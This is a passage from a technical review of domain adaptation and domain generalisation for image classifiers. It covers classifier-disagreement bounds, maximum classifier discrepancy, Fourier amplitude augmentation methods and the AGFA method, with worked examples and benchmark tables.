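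Unlabelled images alone cannot rule out such cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that if two labellings of the target are both compatible with the source data and the target images, no method can determine which error rate is correct. Disagreement can therefore be used to estimate error only under some assumption about the shift.

In experiments, disagreement between classifiers is often closely linked to their error. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) study this link in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, using models that differ only in the randomness of their training. Across many models, target error is often a linear function of source error, and when it is, target and source disagreement follow the same linear relation. They work out when this happens in a simplified regression model, and their experiments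 on corrupted photographs and medical images agree with the theory.

### Searching for disagreement in domain adaptation

Two networks trained on the same photographs may agree almost everywhere, including where both are wrong. Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore trained them to disagree. Their model has one feature extractor and two classifiers, which start from different random weights. Training repeats three steps:

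1. Train the extractor and both classifiers to label the source images correctly.
2. Hold the extractor fixed and train the classifiers to differ as much as possible on the unlabelled target images while still labelling the source correctly.
3. Hold the classifiers fixed and train the extractor to reduce their disagreement on the target, usually with several updates for each batch.

The second step trains the two classifiers to disagree, which approximates the supremum in the bound. The third moves target features to where both classifiers give the same answer. In a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, the target was the source rotated by 30 degrees. After training on the source alone, the classifiers' decision boundaries nearly coincided. The second step separated the boundaries over the target points. The third brought them back together, and the classifiers then labelled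 most target points correctly.

Maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD) raised accuracy on MNIST digits from 67.1% without adaptation to 96.2%, with house numbers as the source. On VisDA, where the source is computer renderings of objects in 12 classes and the target is photographs, it raised accuracy from 52.4% to 71.9% and improved every class. Domain-adversarial training reached 57.4% on VisDA and did worse than no adaptation in five classes. This fits Saito and colleagues' argument that matching two domains as a whole can leave target features close to the boundaries between classes.

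### Reversing the search

Domain generalisation has no target images on which to measure disagreement. Kim and colleagues reverse the search by making the target itself the thing to choose:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{T}\ \sup_{h_1,h_2\in\mathcal{H}_S(\theta)} d_T(h_1,h_2)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the feature extractor. In domain adaptation, $T$ is given and only the classifiers are chosen to maximise disagreement. In this method, a generator also produces a $T$ that increases their disagreement, and the extractor learns features that make the classifiers agree even on that $T$. Keeping Saito and colleagues' two adversarial classifiers would have required nesting one adversarial search inside another, so Kim and colleagues use a probability distribution over classifiers instead.

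If the generator can produce the real target domain, the discrepancy on that target cannot exceed the maximum over the generator's domains, and the bound applies with the target's own joint error. Otherwise, the bound gives no guarantee for the target. The generator also needs limits, because classifiers that are perfect on photographs can disagree on almost every image of random noise, and training them to agree on noise does not prepare them for sketches.

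### Does the argument hold up?

Methods based on MCD usually leave out the joint error because it depends on target labels. Zhang and Harada (2019) explain in *A General Upper Bound for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* how this can fail. When the classifiers disagree over a target horse, the extractor can reduce the discrepancy equally well by moving the horse's features to the horse side of both boundaries or to the guitar side. If many horses end up among the guitars, the joint error rises and the target error can stay high. Zhang and Harada also question requiring both classifiers to fit the source perfectly, because the correct rule for the target may not do so under a large shift. Their bound includes the joint error, and their method lets one classifier fit the source less closely.

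Researchers can measure the joint error when they have the target labels. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) measured it for about 12,000 networks trained by ERM on rotated digits, VLCS and PACS. It was mostly small, but the bound was loose because the divergence between source and target was large, even for networks that generalised well. For example, suppose a horizontal line separates two classes and the target is the source shifted far to the right. A vertical line then separates the domains perfectly, but the horizontal line still classifies both without error.

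The bound was also a poor guide to which networks would generalise. One version, based on disagreement between pairs of classifiers, had a rank correlation of 0.509 with target error when it included the joint error and 0.152 when it did not. In practice, only the version without the joint error is available. The entropy of a single network's predictions on the target, which also needs no labels, had a correlation of 0.734.

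These results are stronger evidence against the general bound than against MCD, because Vedantam and colleagues did not restrict the classifiers to those that fit the source. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) shows that this restriction can make a large difference. It gives a two-dimensional example in which the general divergence takes its maximum value, so the bound allows an error of 100%. In the same example, a classifier that has to agree with the original on the source can differ from it on only about half of the target.

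They turned this into a practical test by training a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with a given network on the source images and disagree with it as much as possible on unlabelled target images. The disagreement gives an upper limit on the network's target error. Across 11 image datasets, the limit held in 98.9% of cases for networks trained without domain-adversarial methods. It differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average, mostly because it was too high. Real labels are not chosen to make a network fail, so the worst critic usually overstates the error. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, attribute part of this overestimate to target images that closely resemble source images, where the critic has to agree and disagree with the network at once. Giving those images less weight brought the estimates closer to the true error.

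For networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, the limit held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this, because features that make two domains hard to tell apart also leave the critic little room to disagree. MCD training reduces disagreement directly, so the same problem probably affects it, though they didn't test it. Low disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of low error once a network has been trained to produce it. (A more cautious version of the test, with a critic that used all the network's features, held in every case, but its average gap from the true error was 28 points for ordinary networks and 19 for domain-adversarial ones.)

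### Are two classifiers enough?

The supremum covers every pair of classifiers that fit the source, but Saito and colleagues trained only one pair. In *Multiple Classifiers Based Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Yang, Kim and Wang (2021) used more than two classifiers and summed the disagreement over all pairs of them.

| Classifiers | Pairs | House numbers to MNIST | USPS to MNIST | VisDA |
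|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 96.2% | 94.1% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 3 | 98.2% | 97.0% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 81.1% |
| 6 | 15 | 98.9% | 96.6% | 82.5% |

The gain from a third classifier suggests that one pair misses much of the possible disagreement, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of approximating the supremum better from the effects of other differences. The sum of disagreements grows with the number of pairs, so the extractor is trained more strongly to reduce disagreement. The two-classifier scores are also the ones Saito and colleagues published, and the batch size on VisDA was different.

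Measuring disagreement adds a further approximation. The bound counts how often the two classifiers' labels differ, which gives no gradient, so Saito and colleagues average the absolute differences between the classifiers' probabilities instead. With two classes, if A gives "horse" a probability of 0.51 and B gives it 0.49, their labels differ but the measured discrepancy is only 0.02. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.55, both classifiers assign the label "horse" but the discrepancy is 0.44. Training can therefore reduce the measure without changing any label. Rosenfeld and Garg found that two other substitutes from earlier work produced less actual disagreement in labels than a loss they designed for the purpose.

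### Disagreement or loss when labels are known

When synthetic images inherit their labels, the adversary can maximise either loss or disagreement, and the two objectives favour different images. The table shows three synthetic images labelled "horse", with "guitar" as the only other class. The loss is the logarithmic loss averaged over the two classifiers.

| A's probability of "horse" | B's probability of "horse" | Average loss | Discrepancy |
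|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |

Loss is highest when both classifiers call an image labelled "horse" a guitar. If the image still shows a horse, this is a serious error that disagreement would miss. If the adversary has turned the horse into a guitar, the label is wrong and training on the image would do harm. The loss is the same in both cases. An adversary that maximises disagreement gains nothing from making a clear guitar, because both classifiers would agree on it, so it is less likely to produce mislabelled images. It is still rewarded for images too garbled to belong to any class.

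Disagreement can also reveal a weakness that the current model's loss does not. If the current model is A, its loss on the image in the middle row is only 0.11. But B fits the source data equally well and misclassifies that image. The source data fit both rules, so another training run might have produced B.

Kim and colleagues combine the two objectives in a supervised discrepancy, which requires all plausible classifiers to score the labelled class clearly above the others. On PACS, adding labels raised accuracy from 81.8% to 84.7% on sketches and from 83.8% to 85.2% on cartoons, with smaller gains on art and photographs. Without labels, the average was 87.95%, slightly below the published 88.1% for SWAD, which averages a network's weights during training and uses no adversary. Kim and colleagues' method also includes SWAD, so maximising disagreement alone seems to have added nothing on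 this benchmark. They did not test an adversary that maximised only the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement adds anything once labels are available.

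## Can an image's style be changed through its Fourier amplitude without changing its label?

Fourier methods aim to change an image's style but not its content by altering its amplitude spectrum and keeping its phase spectrum fixed. Moderate changes usually preserve the label, but this is not guaranteed. Amplitude changes can also produce only some of the shifts found in real data.

### Amplitude and phase in four pixels

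For one colour channel with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, the Fourier transform gives each wave in the image the value

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{r,c} b(r,c)\,\exp\big[-2\pi i\,(ur/H+vc/W)\big]$$

Here $b(r,c)$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$, counting from zero, and the wave repeats $u$ times down the image and $v$ times across it. Each $F(u,v)$ is a complex number $A\,e^{iP}$, where the amplitude $A$ is the strength of the wave and the phase $P$ determines where its crests lie. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The inverse transform adds the waves together to recover the original image exactly.

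A row of four pixels can show what amplitude and phase each do. If the pixels are (5, 1, 1, 1), the Fourier value at frequency 0 is their sum, 8. At frequency 1 it is $5-i-1+i=4$, and the values at frequencies 2 and 3 are also 4. All four values are positive real numbers, so every phase is zero.

| Signal | Amplitudes | Phases | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 1, 1) | 8, 4, 4, 4 | All 0° | – |
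| (3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 8, 2, 2, 2 | All 0° | Same peak, half the contrast |
| (1, 5, 1, 1) | 8, 4, 4, 4 | 0°, −90°, 180°, 90° | Peak moved one pixel |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined where the amplitude is 0 | Peak gone |
| (4, 1.5, 1, 1.5) | 8, 3, 2, 3 | All 0° | Softer, wider peak |

Halving the last three amplitudes leaves the bright pixel in place and halves its contrast with its neighbours, which looks like a change of style. Moving the bright pixel changes only the phases, so the phases encode its location. But the amplitudes also affect content, since setting the last three to zero erases the peak. The last row has the same phases as the first, so only the amplitudes distinguish a narrow peak from a wide one.

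A method that edits amplitudes must also preserve a symmetry. Pixel values are real numbers, so every frequency has a partner with the same amplitude and the opposite phase. The imaginary parts of the two waves cancel. In the four-pixel signal, frequencies 1 and 3 are partners. Raising the amplitude of frequency 1 from 4 to 8 without changing frequency 3 would make the second pixel $1+i$, which is not a valid pixel value. Amplitudes taken from another real image already have this symmetry, so the reconstructed image stays real.

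### What Oppenheim and Lim showed

The belief that phase carries meaning usually rests on *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981). Oppenheim and Lim took the Fourier transform of a picture, set all the amplitudes to one and transformed it back, and the objects were still recognisable. When they kept the amplitudes and set the phases to zero, the picture was unrecognisable. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had already described such an amplitude-only image as a small bright region on a dark background. When Oppenheim and Lim swapped the amplitudes of two pictures, each result looked like the picture that had supplied its phases. Recorded sentences behaved the same way, and crystallographers had found something similar in maps of atomic structure twenty years earlier.

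They offered two informal explanations. The first is that lines and edges occur at particular places, and phase records position. The second is that the amplitudes of natural pictures fall off at high frequencies, so making them all equal boosts fine detail and sharpens edges. The result looked more natural when they replaced the constant amplitude with the average amplitude of five unrelated pictures. Today's amplitude-swapping methods do something similar.

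Oppenheim and Lim also describe signals that can't be recognised from phase alone. When only the phase is kept, a steady vowel loses the resonances that identify it, and a signal built to have zero phase, such as a sentence joined in the right way to its own reversal, becomes a single click. They suggest that phase is enough for recognition when the amplitude spectrum is fairly smooth, but they don't call any of their explanations conclusive.

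One of their results counts against a clean separation. They prove that, under mild conditions, the phase determines a finite image up to its overall brightness scale. From the phase alone, they reconstructed a picture of 128 by 128 pixels that looked identical to the original after 50 iterations, so the phase must have contained the style as well. However, the theorem applies to phases computed after the image is padded with zeros to twice its height and width, and augmentation methods don't pad. Without padding, different images can share the same phases, as three of the four-pixel signals do.

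The experiments tested what people could recognise in a few pictures and recordings. They did not test whether the differences between photographs and sketches lie in the amplitude, or whether a classifier's labels stay the same when the amplitude changes. Kim and colleagues, whose adversary generates amplitudes, call the division into style and meaning a "widely believed conjecture".

### Swapping and mixing amplitudes

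Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, used the idea for domain adaptation. Their source was street scenes from the video game GTA5, with a label for every pixel, and their target was unlabelled photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. For each game image, they picked a random photograph and copied its amplitudes into a square of low frequencies:

$$x^{s\to t}=\mathcal F^{-1}\big(\big[M_\beta A(x^t)+(1-M_\beta)A(x^s)\big]\,e^{iP(x^s)}\big)$$

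The mask $M_\beta$ is one inside the square and zero outside it. With $\beta=0.09$, the square covers about 3% of the frequencies. The game image takes on the photograph's lighting and colour, but its cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the pixel labels still apply. A larger square brings the image closer to the photograph but adds visible artefacts, and Yang and Soatto kept $\beta$ at or below 0.15.

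A segmentation network trained on these images alone scored 44.6 mIoU on Cityscapes, compared with 42.7 for CyCADA, which trains a separate network to translate the images. Averaging the predictions of three networks with different values of $\beta$, then retraining on the confident ones, raised the score to 50.5. Varying the size of the square from $\beta = 0.01$ to $0.09$ made little difference, with single networks scoring between 44.6 and 45.0.

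Domain generalisation has no target photographs to copy from. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, therefore mixed the amplitudes of two source images across all frequencies:

$$\hat A(x)=(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda A(x'),\qquad \lambda\sim U(0,\eta)$$

The new image keeps the phase and label of $x$. With $\eta=1$, the value used for PACS, the result ranges from no change to a full amplitude swap, depending on $\lambda$. The printed formula for rebuilding the image has a minus sign before the phase, which would rotate every image by 180 degrees and is presumably a misprint.

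The full method, FACT, adds a consistency rule. A second network, the teacher, holds a running average of the first network's weights. Training pushes the first network's prediction for the mixed image towards the teacher's prediction for the original, and its prediction for the original towards the teacher's prediction for the mixed image. The table gives accuracy on each PACS domain after training a ResNet-18 network on the other three.

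| Training | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.9% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| Amplitude mixing only | 83.9% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| Consistency only | 82.7% | 78.1% | 95.4% | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| Both (FACT) | 85.4% | 78.4% | 95.2% | 79.2% | 84.5% |

Amplitude mixing raised accuracy most on art and sketches and hardly at all on cartoons. Xu and colleagues call it crucial to FACT, but consistency training without it gave 2.8 points of FACT's 4.6-point gain. Swapping only the low-frequency amplitudes averaged 82.3% and swapping all amplitudes averaged 82.8%, both slightly below mixing. Xu and colleagues suggest that a partial swap lets the network rely on the unchanged amplitudes, while a full swap is too drastic to learn from. FACT raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 81.5% on four sets of digits and from 64.7% to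 66.6% on OfficeHome, where they limited $\lambda$ to 0.2.

They also give a theoretical reason for the gains. If a feature varies a lot when the amplitude changes, training on the altered images pushes its weight in the final layer towards zero. The argument assumes that some of a network's features depend on amplitude and others on phase, which is much the same as the assumption in question.

Mixing can also damage the content. *FOUND* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes such transformations as sometimes too aggressive for detecting objects in traffic scenes, and applies them to each training image with a probability of only 50%. Amplitude swapping is still used, however. *SemAlign* (2026), a method for training with few labels, draws replacement amplitudes from a store of earlier images and also trains on images with constant amplitude.

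### Adding noise that grows with frequency

Computer-rendered images differ from photographs in a more specific way. Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022), in *PASTA*, compared amplitude spectra across several datasets and found that rendered images vary less from one another at high frequencies. A road in a game, for example, probably has less fine texture than a real one. PASTA therefore multiplies each amplitude by a random factor whose spread grows with frequency:

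$$\hat A(f)=\epsilon\,A(f),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(1,\sigma^2),\qquad \sigma=(\alpha f)^k+\beta$$

Here $f$ runs from 0 at the lowest frequency to 1 at the highest, and $\beta$ is now the minimum amount of noise. The standard settings are $\alpha=3$, $k=2$ and $\beta=0.25$.

PASTA raised the average score of a segmentation network trained on game scenes from 27.4 to 43.8 mIoU on three sets of real street scenes, while RandAugment reached about 35. With SYNTHIA as the training data instead, PASTA's gain was only 3.9 points, slightly less than RandAugment's. On VisDA's photographs, PASTA raised accuracy from 47.2% to 54.4% with a ResNet-101 but only from 56.1% to 58.1% with a vision transformer.

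Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared several amplitude methods on the same network, using game images at reduced resolution.

| Method | Change to the amplitudes | mIoU on real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 27.0 |
| Amplitude jitter | The same random factor for every frequency | 30.7 |
| FDA | Low frequencies swapped with those of six real photographs | 33.0 |
| APR-P | Swapped with those of another training image | 37.5 |
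| Amplitude mixing | Mixed with those of another training image | 39.7 |
| PASTA | Random factors, more variable at high frequencies | 41.9 |

Multiplying every amplitude by the same factor only makes the image brighter or darker, which explains why jitter did little. The test is somewhat unfair to FDA, which normally has a whole target dataset to draw on. Saito and Hotta (2025), in *Domain Generalization through Attenuation of Domain-Specific Information*, argue that amplitude mixing need not help with a single source domain, since the camera and lighting stay the same. Here every training image came from one game, yet mixing raised the score by almost 13 points, perhaps because the game's scenes vary enough in light and colour.

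It matters a great deal which frequencies receive the most noise. In a separate test, PASTA scored 3.9 points higher than uniform noise, while noise that was strongest at low frequencies reduced the score to 8.9, far below the baseline. The amplitudes of natural images are largest at low frequencies, so the same relative change does much more damage there. Very large values of $\alpha$ or $k$ also hide the content of the image.

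Taken literally, though, PASTA's formula also changes the phase. At the highest frequency, the standard settings give $\sigma=9.25$, so nearly half of the random factors are negative. A negative factor inverts a wave, which shifts its phase by 180 degrees. (The formula also draws a separate factor for each of two partner frequencies, which breaks their symmetry and gives the image an imaginary part. If a program discards that part, both partners in effect receive the average of their factors.) PASTA's success is therefore weak evidence that methods should preserve phase. It suggests that a street scene stays recognisable when its strongest, low-frequency waves change little.

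### Does the phase carry style too?

Saito and Hotta tested the separation with a score they call *domain independence*. They passed 300 images from GTA5 and 300 from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, through a vision transformer without training it further. For each image, they then found which of the other 599 had the closest features. The score is the share of images whose nearest neighbour comes from the other dataset. It is zero if the two sets are completely separate and about 0.5 if they are thoroughly mixed.

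The score was 0.19 for images reconstructed from amplitude alone and 0.10 for images reconstructed from phase alone. About 114 of the 600 amplitude-only images had their nearest neighbour in the other dataset, compared with about 60 of the phase-only images. The lower score means that an image's dataset was easier to identify from phase than from amplitude. Saito and Hotta conclude that phase also contains domain-specific information.

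The conclusion is probably right, but the measure is poor evidence for it. GTA5 shows streets, while ImageNet shows animals, tools, food and more. If phase carries content, it should distinguish the two datasets even if it holds no style. The transformer may also extract little from amplitude-only images because they look unlike anything it was trained on, and that would raise their score. A fairer test would use the same kinds of object, such as the horses and guitars in PACS, in two styles.

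Xu and colleagues came closer to such a test by training networks from scratch on one PACS domain at a time, using original, phase-only or amplitude-only images. Phase-only images gave higher accuracy than the originals for 10 of the 12 pairs of different training and test domains. The gain was 21.3 points when training on sketches and testing on cartoons, so amplitude seems to account for much of the difference between those two domains. It was only 2.4 points when training on photographs and testing on sketches. Removing amplitude should have helped far more in that case if amplitude held everything that separates photographs from sketches.

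The results also show that amplitude helps recognition. Phase-only training reduced accuracy on photographs by 11.5 points when the source was cartoons and by 5.4 points when it was art. Amplitude-only training was worse than ordinary training for 15 of the 16 pairs, counting those within one domain, which is unsurprising because amplitude-only images don't preserve where anything is.

Phase itself may not have produced the gains. Phase-only images look much like edge maps. Xu and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.914 (1 would be a perfect match) between phase-only images and the output of a Laplacian filter, a standard edge detector. So training on edge maps might have helped about as much.

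Saito and Hotta's method weakens low frequencies in both amplitude and phase. It raised the average score on real street scenes by 1.4 points over a strong baseline when GTA5 was the source. Because the method changes both at once, the gain doesn't show how much the phase change contributed.

### Which shifts are out of reach?

Changing the amplitudes but not the phases is equivalent to filtering the whole image with one symmetric filter per colour channel. Such a filter can blur, sharpen, add ripples, or alter the overall brightness and tint. But it cannot brighten only the pixel to the right of the peak in the four-pixel signal (5, 1, 1, 1), because the pixels on either side of the peak remain equal whatever the new amplitudes are.

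For the same reason, an amplitude change can make a whole photograph greyer but generally cannot turn a brown horse grey while leaving the grass green. *Language-Driven Dual Style Mixing for Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2025) reports that amplitude mixing changed the overall style of images but not the details of objects or the textures of the background.

Changes of shape are even harder to produce by altering the amplitude. A filter can turn a photograph into something like an edge map, which may be why amplitude mixing helps on sketches. But an artist who draws a horse leaves out most of its coat and may exaggerate its legs. A filter can't do that, or turn a side view of the horse into a front view. Even a small sideways movement of the camera mainly shifts the picture, and a shift changes only the phase.

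Colour can also determine the label. Saito and Hotta point out that grass and pavement have similar shapes in street scenes and differ mainly in colour, so a strong change of tint could make one look like the other while the pixel labels stayed the same.

Amplitude mixing can help when backgrounds change, even though it cannot move or replace the objects in them. A camera trap at a new site, for example, photographs the same species among different trees. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes amplitudes with those of unlabelled target images, most strongly at the frequencies to which the network's loss is most sensitive. This raised the F1 score, which combines missed animals and false alarms, from 31.2 to 35.6 on new camera-trap sites. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where staining differs, it raised accuracy in detecting tumours from 91.4% to 95.7%. Blending in some of the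 target image's pixels as well, to offset the blur and artefacts of amplitude mixing, raised the results to 36.8 and 96.4%. A targeted remedy for changed backgrounds is to cut out the animals and paste them onto other backgrounds, but this requires an outline of each animal.

The gain on the slides arises because a difference in stain is largely a difference in colour. New camera sites probably differ in light and colour as well as scenery, so amplitude mixing can prepare a network for part of the shift. However, these experiments used images from the target domain, which gave the method examples of the light or stain to imitate. Without such images, a method has to choose amplitudes at random or search for those on which the classifier performs worst.

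## How does adversarial amplitude generation work, and what produces its gains?

Kim and colleagues' *Adversarial Generation of Fourier Amplitude* (AGFA) trains a small network to produce the amplitudes on which the current classifier performs worst. When published at ICLR 2023, it had a higher average accuracy than every other method in its comparison on all five DomainBed datasets. Most of its advantage over ordinary training came from averaging the classifier's weights. The adversarial amplitudes added about one percentage point, and on PACS they did so only when the generated images kept their original labels and part of their original amplitude.

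### From random noise to a labelled image

AGFA makes each synthetic image in four steps:

1. Take a source image and its label, and split the image's Fourier transform into an amplitude spectrum $A_S$ and a phase spectrum $P_S$.
2. Feed 100 random numbers to the generator, which outputs an amplitude spectrum $A_G$.
3. Mix the two spectra, $A=\lambda A_G+(1-\lambda)A_S$, with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and a limit $\kappa$.
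4. Combine $A$ with $P_S$, transform back to pixels, and keep the source label.

The generator is a single linear layer, which worked better than deeper networks. It outputs half of the spectrum, and the other half follows from symmetry, so the resulting pixel values are real numbers.

AGFA's generator doesn't take the image whose amplitudes it will change as input, so it can't tailor a spectrum to make one particular horse look like a guitar. ADA finds the worst change for each image separately, but AGFA's generator has to produce spectra that are hard on average, whichever image supplies the phase. Its output is therefore closer to a style that a whole domain could share. However, its objective doesn't reward variety, so it could learn to produce nearly the same spectrum from any random numbers, and most of the variation would then come from $\lambda$.

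Mixing limits how much amplitude the generator can remove. If a wave has an amplitude of 100 in the source image and $\lambda=0.3$, the mixed amplitude is at least 70, because generated amplitudes can't be negative. The formula sets no upper limit, so a generated amplitude of 1,000 would raise the mixed amplitude to 370. In Kim and colleagues' examples, images with unmixed generated amplitudes look like edge maps, while the mixed versions stay close to the originals.

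### A distribution over classifiers

To measure disagreement, AGFA needs many classifiers that all fit the source. It gets them by making the last layer of the network random. The earlier layers form an ordinary feature extractor $\phi_\theta$ with one set of parameters, and the last layer gives each class $j$ a score:

$$f_j(x)=w_j^\top\phi_\theta(x)$$

The weights $w_j$ have a probability distribution, and each draw from it is a different classifier. Before training, every weight has a standard Gaussian distribution, the *prior*. The source data turn this into a *posterior*, which favours weights that label the source images correctly. The exact posterior has no simple formula, so Kim and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian $Q$ that has a mean $m_j$ and a diagonal covariance matrix $V_j$ for each class. They fit $Q$ by maximising the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO):

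$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\big[\log P(y\mid x,W,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The first term is high when classifiers drawn from $Q$ give the right labels on the source $S$. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises $Q$ for moving away from the prior $P$. Since the weights are Gaussian, each class score is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu_j=m_j^\top\phi_\theta(x)$ and variance $\sigma_j^2=\phi_\theta(x)^\top V_j\,\phi_\theta(x)$.

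This variance tends to be large for images unlike the source. Suppose one feature responds to pencil hatching and no source photograph activates it. The source labels then don't constrain that feature's weight, so the weight keeps its prior variance of 1. If a synthetic image activates the feature at strength 2, this adds $2^2\times1=4$ to the variance of every class score, and different classifiers may label the image quite differently.

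The distribution $Q$ covers fewer classifiers than the theory requires, because they all share one feature extractor. If the extractor has discarded a horse's outline, every classifier drawn from $Q$ relies on colour, and the method finds no disagreement where they all make the same mistake.

### The supervised discrepancy loss

The labels are safe from disagreement if a pessimistic score for the correct class still beats an optimistic score for every other class. The *supervised maximum classifier discrepancy* (SMCD) measures how far the synthetic domain $T$ falls short of this:

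$$\mathrm{SMCD}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\Big[1+\max_{j\neq y}\big(\mu_j+\alpha\sigma_j\big)-\big(\mu_y-\alpha\sigma_y\big)\Big]_+$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, and the 1 is a required margin. With $\alpha=1.96$, a score falls below its pessimistic value 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the correct class has a mean score of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the runner-up has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The pessimistic score for the correct class is $3.0-1.96\times0.5=2.02$. The optimistic score for the runner-up is $1.0+1.96\times0.4=1.784$. The loss is $1+1.784-2.02=0.764$. If both standard deviations double, the loss rises to $1+2.568-1.04=2.528$, although the correct class still has the higher mean score. A classifier drawn from the distribution would now rank the runner-up above the correct class about 6% of the time, compared with about 0.1%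 before.

If both deviations were zero, the loss in this example would also be zero, because the correct class leads by more than the margin. The formula would then be an ordinary hinge loss, which depends only on how far the correct class leads the others.

Kim and colleagues also tested an unsupervised version, which treats the class with the highest score as the correct one. The two versions differ when the classifiers agree on a wrong answer.

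| Image | Correct class | Other class | Unsupervised loss | SMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fairly certain | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Correct on average, deviations doubled | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 2.528 | 2.528 |
| Wrong and fairly certain | 1.0 ± 0.4 | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 0.764 | 4.764 |

SMCD rewards the generator more for changing an image of a horse into a clear image of a guitar than for making the classifiers disagree. It therefore loses the protection against wrong labels that comes from rewarding disagreement alone. AGFA relies on the source phase and the mixing step for that protection instead.

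Kim and colleagues argue that SMCD also reduces the joint error, the term in the Ben-David bound that earlier discrepancy methods left out, because it trains all plausible classifiers to label $T$ correctly. This is true for the synthetic domain $T$ if its labels are right. But the bound for real sketches contains the joint error on those sketches, and training on $T$ reduces that error only to the extent that $T$ resembles them.

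### The training loop

Half of each training batch consists of source images and the other half of synthetic ones. The algorithm alternates between two updates:

1. With the generator fixed, change the feature extractor and the distribution $Q$ to minimise $-\mathrm{ELBO}+\eta\,\mathrm{SMCD}$.
2. With the model fixed, change the generator to maximise SMCD.

The weight $\eta$ is 0.1 for every dataset. In the first update, SMCD affects only the feature extractor, and only the ELBO updates $Q$. Otherwise the model could lower the discrepancy by shrinking the variances in $V_j$, which would make the classifiers agree without any evidence from the source data. At test time, AGFA uses the mean weights $m_j$ as a single ordinary classifier.

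### Averaging the weights

AGFA averages the network's parameters over many training steps instead of keeping those from the last step, following *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021). The averaging starts when the loss on held-out source images stops improving. It ends when that loss has stayed well above its level at the start of averaging (30% above on most datasets) for several checks in a row. Every step in between counts equally, while an older method, stochastic weight averaging, uses only occasional snapshots.

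SWAD aims for a *flat minimum*, a region where small changes in the parameters barely change the loss. Suppose that moving from photographs to sketches shifts the lowest point of the loss by 0.1 along one parameter. The loss of a network at the old minimum then increases by 0.01 if the curvature there is 2, and by 1 if it is 200. Cha and colleagues prove a bound on target error that contains the worst loss within a small neighbourhood of the parameters, so their argument is also worst-case, but over parameters instead of domains.

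Cha and colleagues measured flatter minima for SWAD than for ordinary training, but flatness may not explain all of SWAD's gains. SAM, an optimiser that seeks flat minima directly, averaged 64.5% on the five datasets, against 66.9% for SWAD, and combining the two gave 65.5%. They suggest that SAM makes successive weights too similar for averaging to help as much.

### The results in 2023

Kim and colleagues compared the methods using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, holding out each domain in turn. They ran AGFA and the two amplitude-mixing methods themselves and took the ERM and SWAD results from Cha and colleagues.

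| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.2% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 47.8% | 44.0% | 64.2% |
| FACT with SWAD | 88.1% | 77.7% | 70.6% | 51.0% | 46.7% | 66.8% |
| Amplitude mixing with SWAD | 88.1% | 78.2% | 70.3% | 51.2% | 46.4% | 66.8% |
| SWAD | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| AGFA | 89.3% | 79.5% | 71.5% | 52.4% | 47.1% | 68.0% |

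AGFA's average is 3.8 points above ERM's, and SWAD alone accounts for 2.7 of them. Mixing the amplitudes of real images, as Xu and colleagues do in FACT, did not improve SWAD's average, since it helped on TerraIncognita but hurt on VLCS.

AGFA's gain over SWAD ranges from 0.4 points on VLCS to 2.4 on TerraIncognita. As a share of SWAD's errors, the gain is largest on PACS, where AGFA removed about 10% of them, compared with 5% on TerraIncognita, 3% on OfficeHome, 2% on VLCS and 1% on DomainNet. A method that alters style ought to help on PACS, where style changes most plainly between domains. But DomainNet's domains also differ largely in style, and the improvement there was small, although it appeared in all six. Accuracy on quick drawings, the hardest domain, rose from 16.1% to 16.7%.

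On TerraIncognita, where the domains are camera locations, more than half of AGFA's gain came from one location, L100, where accuracy rose from 55.4% to 61.0%. The other three locations gained 1.4 points on average. Simple amplitude mixing with SWAD reached 51.2% accuracy and achieved half of AGFA's improvement without an adversary.

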